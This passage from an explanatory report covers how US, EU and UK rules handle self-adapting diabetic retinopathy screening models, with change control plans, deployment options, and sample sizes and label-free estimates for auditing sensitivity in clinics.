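Device rules generally require another review when a change is significant enough to affect safety or performance, so even a small change in parameters could require one. So could changing the referral threshold, because this directly alters sensitivity. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) asks how the manufacturer of a continuously trained model can ever be certain that its latest change does not require another review.

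Reviewing every change separately would be impractical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 269 days to clear version 2.3 of the retinal system IDx-DR, according to *K213037 IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of the FDA's public record. A model that updated after every 32 photographs would have changed many times before the first review ended.

### What the FDA expects in a change plan

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without another submission, provided it follows the plan exactly. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022.

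The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It has the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which is the source of the details in the second column below. The third column gives a hypothetical plan for adapting a retinal model once at each clinic.

| Part of the plan | What it should contain | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
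| Description of modifications | Each change and the reason for it; whether it is automatic or manual; whether it applies everywhere or only at some sites; how often it happens | Engineers recompute the batch-normalisation statistics once, when a clinic installs one of three named cameras |
| Modification protocol: data | How the manufacturer collects and labels data, and keeps test data separate | 2,000 ungraded photographs for adaptation, and graded photographs of other patients for testing |
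| Modification protocol: retraining | What may change, by what method, and what triggers it | No other parameter changes, and the settings are the same at every clinic |
| Modification protocol: performance | Measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, with comparisons against the original and the latest version | Sensitivity no more than two points below the original model's, with a limit on lost specificity |
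| Modification protocol: updates | How the manufacturer installs the change, informs users and monitors the result | The screen shows the clinic's version number, and staff can restore the original |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | A clinic with unusually sick patients could distort the statistics |

If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the failure can't be resolved, the plan should require the manufacturer to record the failure and leave the device unchanged. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

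A plan can cover new makes of camera, which is useful for retinal software because clearance can be limited to specific cameras. The FDA clearance for AEYE-DS, for instance, names two cameras, the Topcon NW400 and the Optomed Aurora, so a clinic using a Canon falls outside it, however well the model might perform there. But a plan must keep the device within its intended use, so it could not turn a retinopathy detector into a glaucoma detector.

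In principle, plans can also include automatic and site-specific changes. The FDA will consider automatic updates, but notes that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit how much the model can change. For site-specific changes, it wants manufacturers to explain which local conditions justify them.

The performance test is probably the hardest requirement for test-time adaptation to meet. An adaptation method may change the model without labels, but the manufacturer needs graded photographs to show that the changed model meets its criteria. If the method updates the model after every batch, the manufacturer can't run a new labelled test each time and would have to show in advance that every model within the permitted limits is safe. No retinal study described so far has attempted that.

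Radiology is further ahead, as the FDA (2026) published an order in June creating a device type for quantitative imaging software with a PCCP. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the labelling of these devices to describe, among other things, compatible imaging hardware, current performance and situations in which the device may fail.

### The European Union

An AI medical device sold in the EU must satisfy both the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act. The MDR already applies, and it requires manufacturers to submit significant device changes to a notified body, the independent organisation that certifies their devices. The AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems, on matters such as data quality, logging and human oversight.

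Those duties were due to apply to most AI medical devices from 2 August 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028, as the industry association MedTech Europe reported. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

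The amendment did not exempt medical devices. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the industry asked for a single set of requirements under the device rules but didn't get it, while industrial AI won an exemption. A separate proposal to revise the MDR, which the European Commission published on 16 December 2025, might still release devices from the high-risk duties, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026). Until that proposal becomes law, manufacturers have to plan for both sets of rules.

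The AI Act allows for models that keep learning. Under Article 43(4) of the 2024 text, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider defined it in advance and included it in the original assessment. Article 15(4) requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. Pseudo-label training creates this risk because the model learns from its own grades. The MDR has no matching exemption for planned changes, so a change permitted under the AI Act may still need review by the manufacturer's notified body.

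Hospitals should be careful about adapting a purchased model themselves. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 don't yet formally provide for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), although the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports their use. The MHRA agreed five guiding principles with the FDA and Health Canada, published them in *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, and said at the time that it would publish its own guidance in 2024. But the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which reports on a February 2026 meeting, describes the existing guidance as high-level and untested in practice.

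People from industry, the NHS and regulators attended the workshop, and their views are not MHRA policy. They agreed that a plan should not cover any change that raises the device's risk class, and many would also exclude changes that the manufacturer can't adequately monitor. They were also concerned about cumulative change. If each monthly update is allowed to lower sensitivity by half a percentage point compared with the previous version, a model could lose six points in a year without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original, as the FDA recommends, prevents this.

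A national commission is advising the MHRA on a framework for AI in healthcare that is due in 2026, according to the British Orthopaedic Association's *Reference Materials and NICE*. Until the framework is published, a UK manufacturer that wants to sell a self-adapting retinal model should discuss each kind of change with the body that approves its device.

### Does any authorised retinal device adapt itself?

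No authorised retinal device is known to change its own parameters in clinical use. The FDA's *TPLC* database defines retinal diagnostic software as a product that "incorporates an adaptive algorithm", but this doesn't mean that products in this class keep learning after they are sold. The wording dates from the FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, the first device in the class.

The public record for IDx-DR v2.3 shows no authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Neither does the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) for iPredict-DR, which the agency cleared on 2 July 2026. Without one, a manufacturer would probably need a new clearance whenever adaptation significantly changed its device. Eyenuk, for example, obtained a separate FDA clearance for version 2.2.0 of its EyeArt system.

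These records don't rule out a plan for EyeArt or AEYE-DS, or a self-adapting product sold only outside the United States. A hospital should ask the manufacturer whether any parameter, stored statistic or threshold can change after installation.

### Three ways to deploy

A clinic can keep the model frozen, adapt it once and then lock it, or let it adapt continuously. Each option requires different checks and records.

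| | Frozen | Adapted once per site, then locked | Adapted continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revalidate | The model at each site before launch, and after a change of camera, preprocessing or version | The adapted model on graded patients not used for adaptation, alongside the frozen model; again after every new adaptation | The update procedure before launch, then the current version at fixed intervals |
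| Log | Version, threshold, camera, photographs and result for each patient | The same, plus the adaptation photographs, the settings and both sets of parameters | The same, plus every set of parameters, the order of the photographs and every reset |
| Be able to restore | Human grading | The frozen model or human grading | Any earlier version or human grading |

The versions of a continuously adapted model are easy to store but take a lot of work to validate. The service in the earlier example makes 625 updates a year. If only the normalisation layers of a ResNet-50 change, a year's versions take up about 270 megabytes, and even 625 complete copies would need only about 59 gigabytes.

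Restoring an old version also doesn't correct the results the faulty one has already given. If a bad update went unnoticed for four weeks at a clinic with 100 patients a week, staff would have to regrade about 400 people and contact anyone whose result changed. Participants in the MHRA workshop pointed out that returning to a service without AI may be difficult once staffing and working practices have changed. A clinic that names human grading as its fallback therefore has to keep enough trained graders to provide it.

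The frozen model should be the first choice if it passes the local test, because it has the fewest ways to fail. Adapting once is reasonable when the frozen model fails because of a stable change, such as a new camera, and the adapted version passes on separate patients. Continuous adaptation is hard to justify for routine screening at present, because most clinics change cameras so rarely that they can stop and test a new version each time.

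### How many patients a labelled audit needs

Even a frozen model can get worse in use as lenses age, staff leave and the patients change. A labelled audit checks for this by comparing the model's results with specialists' grades for recent patients.

Suppose sensitivity for referable disease was 0.90 at launch ($p_0$), and the clinic wants to detect a fall to 0.80 ($p_1$). It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of referable cases it needs is approximately

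$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2=\left(\frac{0.494+0.337}{0.10}\right)^2\approx69$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If 10% of patients have referable disease, specialists have to grade about 690 patients to find 69 cases. Smaller falls need far more:

| Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to | Referable cases | Patients at 10% prevalence | Patients at 5% prevalence | Weeks at 50 patients a week, 10% prevalence |
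|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 253 | 2,530 | 5,060 | 51 |
| 0.80 | 69 | 690 | 1,380 | 14 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 200 | 400 | 4 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed because missed cases come in whole numbers. With 69 cases, the clinic could raise an alarm at 12 or more misses. An exact calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 4% and a 75% chance of detecting the fall, so the clinic should plan for somewhat more than 69 cases. Repeating the audit also increases the chance of a false alarm. Four independent audits a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 19% chance of producing at least one.

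Grading only a sample of patients spreads out the work but delays detection of a fall in sensitivity. If specialists grade a random fifth of the 50 weekly patients, they need 69 weeks to collect 69 referable cases. In that time, a model whose sensitivity had fallen to 0.80 would miss about 55 referable patients in the ungraded group, twice as many as at 0.90. Grading every patient for 14 weeks is usually safer than grading a sample for more than a year.

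### Can small clinics afford repeated validation?

The case for repeating local validation is that no one can predict from an approval or a good result elsewhere how one clinic's cameras, patients and staff will change. The strongest objection is that each audit needs many patients and a lot of specialist time. A clinic that sees 1,000 patients a year would need more than eight months to complete one 690-patient audit. If two specialists each spent three minutes per patient, grading would take a combined 69 hours, not counting the time to settle disagreements. An audit of proliferative disease at 2% prevalence would need about 3,450 patients, which would take the same clinic about three and a half years.

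The cost of an audit depends on whether people still grade every patient. If they do, the clinic already has most of the labels it needs and only has to compare them with the model's results. If the model has replaced human graders for the patients it passes, the clinic has to pay for much of the grading that the software was supposed to save.

Small clinics can share an audit, but pooling can hide a failure at one of them. Suppose five equal clinics pool their cases, and sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.70 at one of them. The pooled sensitivity falls only to 0.86. Detecting that drop takes about 386 pooled cases, whereas detecting the drop at the failing clinic takes about 20 of its own. A regional service could pool clinics that use the same camera and model version, report each clinic's results separately, and audit a clinic on its own after an equipment change or a suspicious result.

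Clinics that use the same frozen model can combine their evidence about it, but once each clinic has adapted its own copy, a result from one is much weaker evidence about the others. This gives small clinics a further reason to prefer a frozen model. The manufacturer or the screening programme should also pay for part of the audit, since both benefit from its findings.

### Estimating performance without labels

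Label-free estimates can provide a warning within days, using only the model's outputs. One method adds up its predicted probabilities of referable disease. If the probabilities are well calibrated, their sum over any group of patients is the expected number of cases in that group, so

$$\text{estimated sensitivity}=\frac{\text{sum of probabilities for flagged patients}}{\text{sum of probabilities for all patients}}$$

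Suppose the model flags 150 of 1,000 patients. The predicted probabilities of disease add up to 90 for the flagged patients and 10 for the other 850, so the estimated sensitivity is 90/(90 + 10), or 90%.

Now suppose a dirty lens hides the lesions of ten patients the model would otherwise have flagged, and their probabilities fall from 0.90 to 0.02 each. The probabilities now sum to 81 for flagged patients and 10.2 for the rest, so the estimate is still 89%. But if 100 patients really have the disease, the model now detects 80 of them instead of 90. The estimate barely reflects this fall because it assumes that a patient with a probability of 0.02 has a 2% chance of disease, which the dirty lens has made untrue.

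Adaptation can make the estimate worse. Entropy minimisation pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the sum for unflagged patients shrinks and the estimated sensitivity rises towards 100%, whether or not the model has improved. Recalibrating on graded local photographs helps only until the next shift or update. Like the earlier tests on unlabelled photographs, these estimates can't detect a change in the local grading rules.

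Sensitivity estimates made without labels are still useful for deciding when to collect labels. A clinic can track the estimate every week for each camera, along with the shares of patients who are flagged or whose images are ungradable. If the flagged share on one camera falls from 15% to 10% while the other camera's stays the same, staff can inspect the lens that day and have specialists grade the images of that camera's recent patients. But a steady estimate is not a good enough reason to cancel the next labelled audit.
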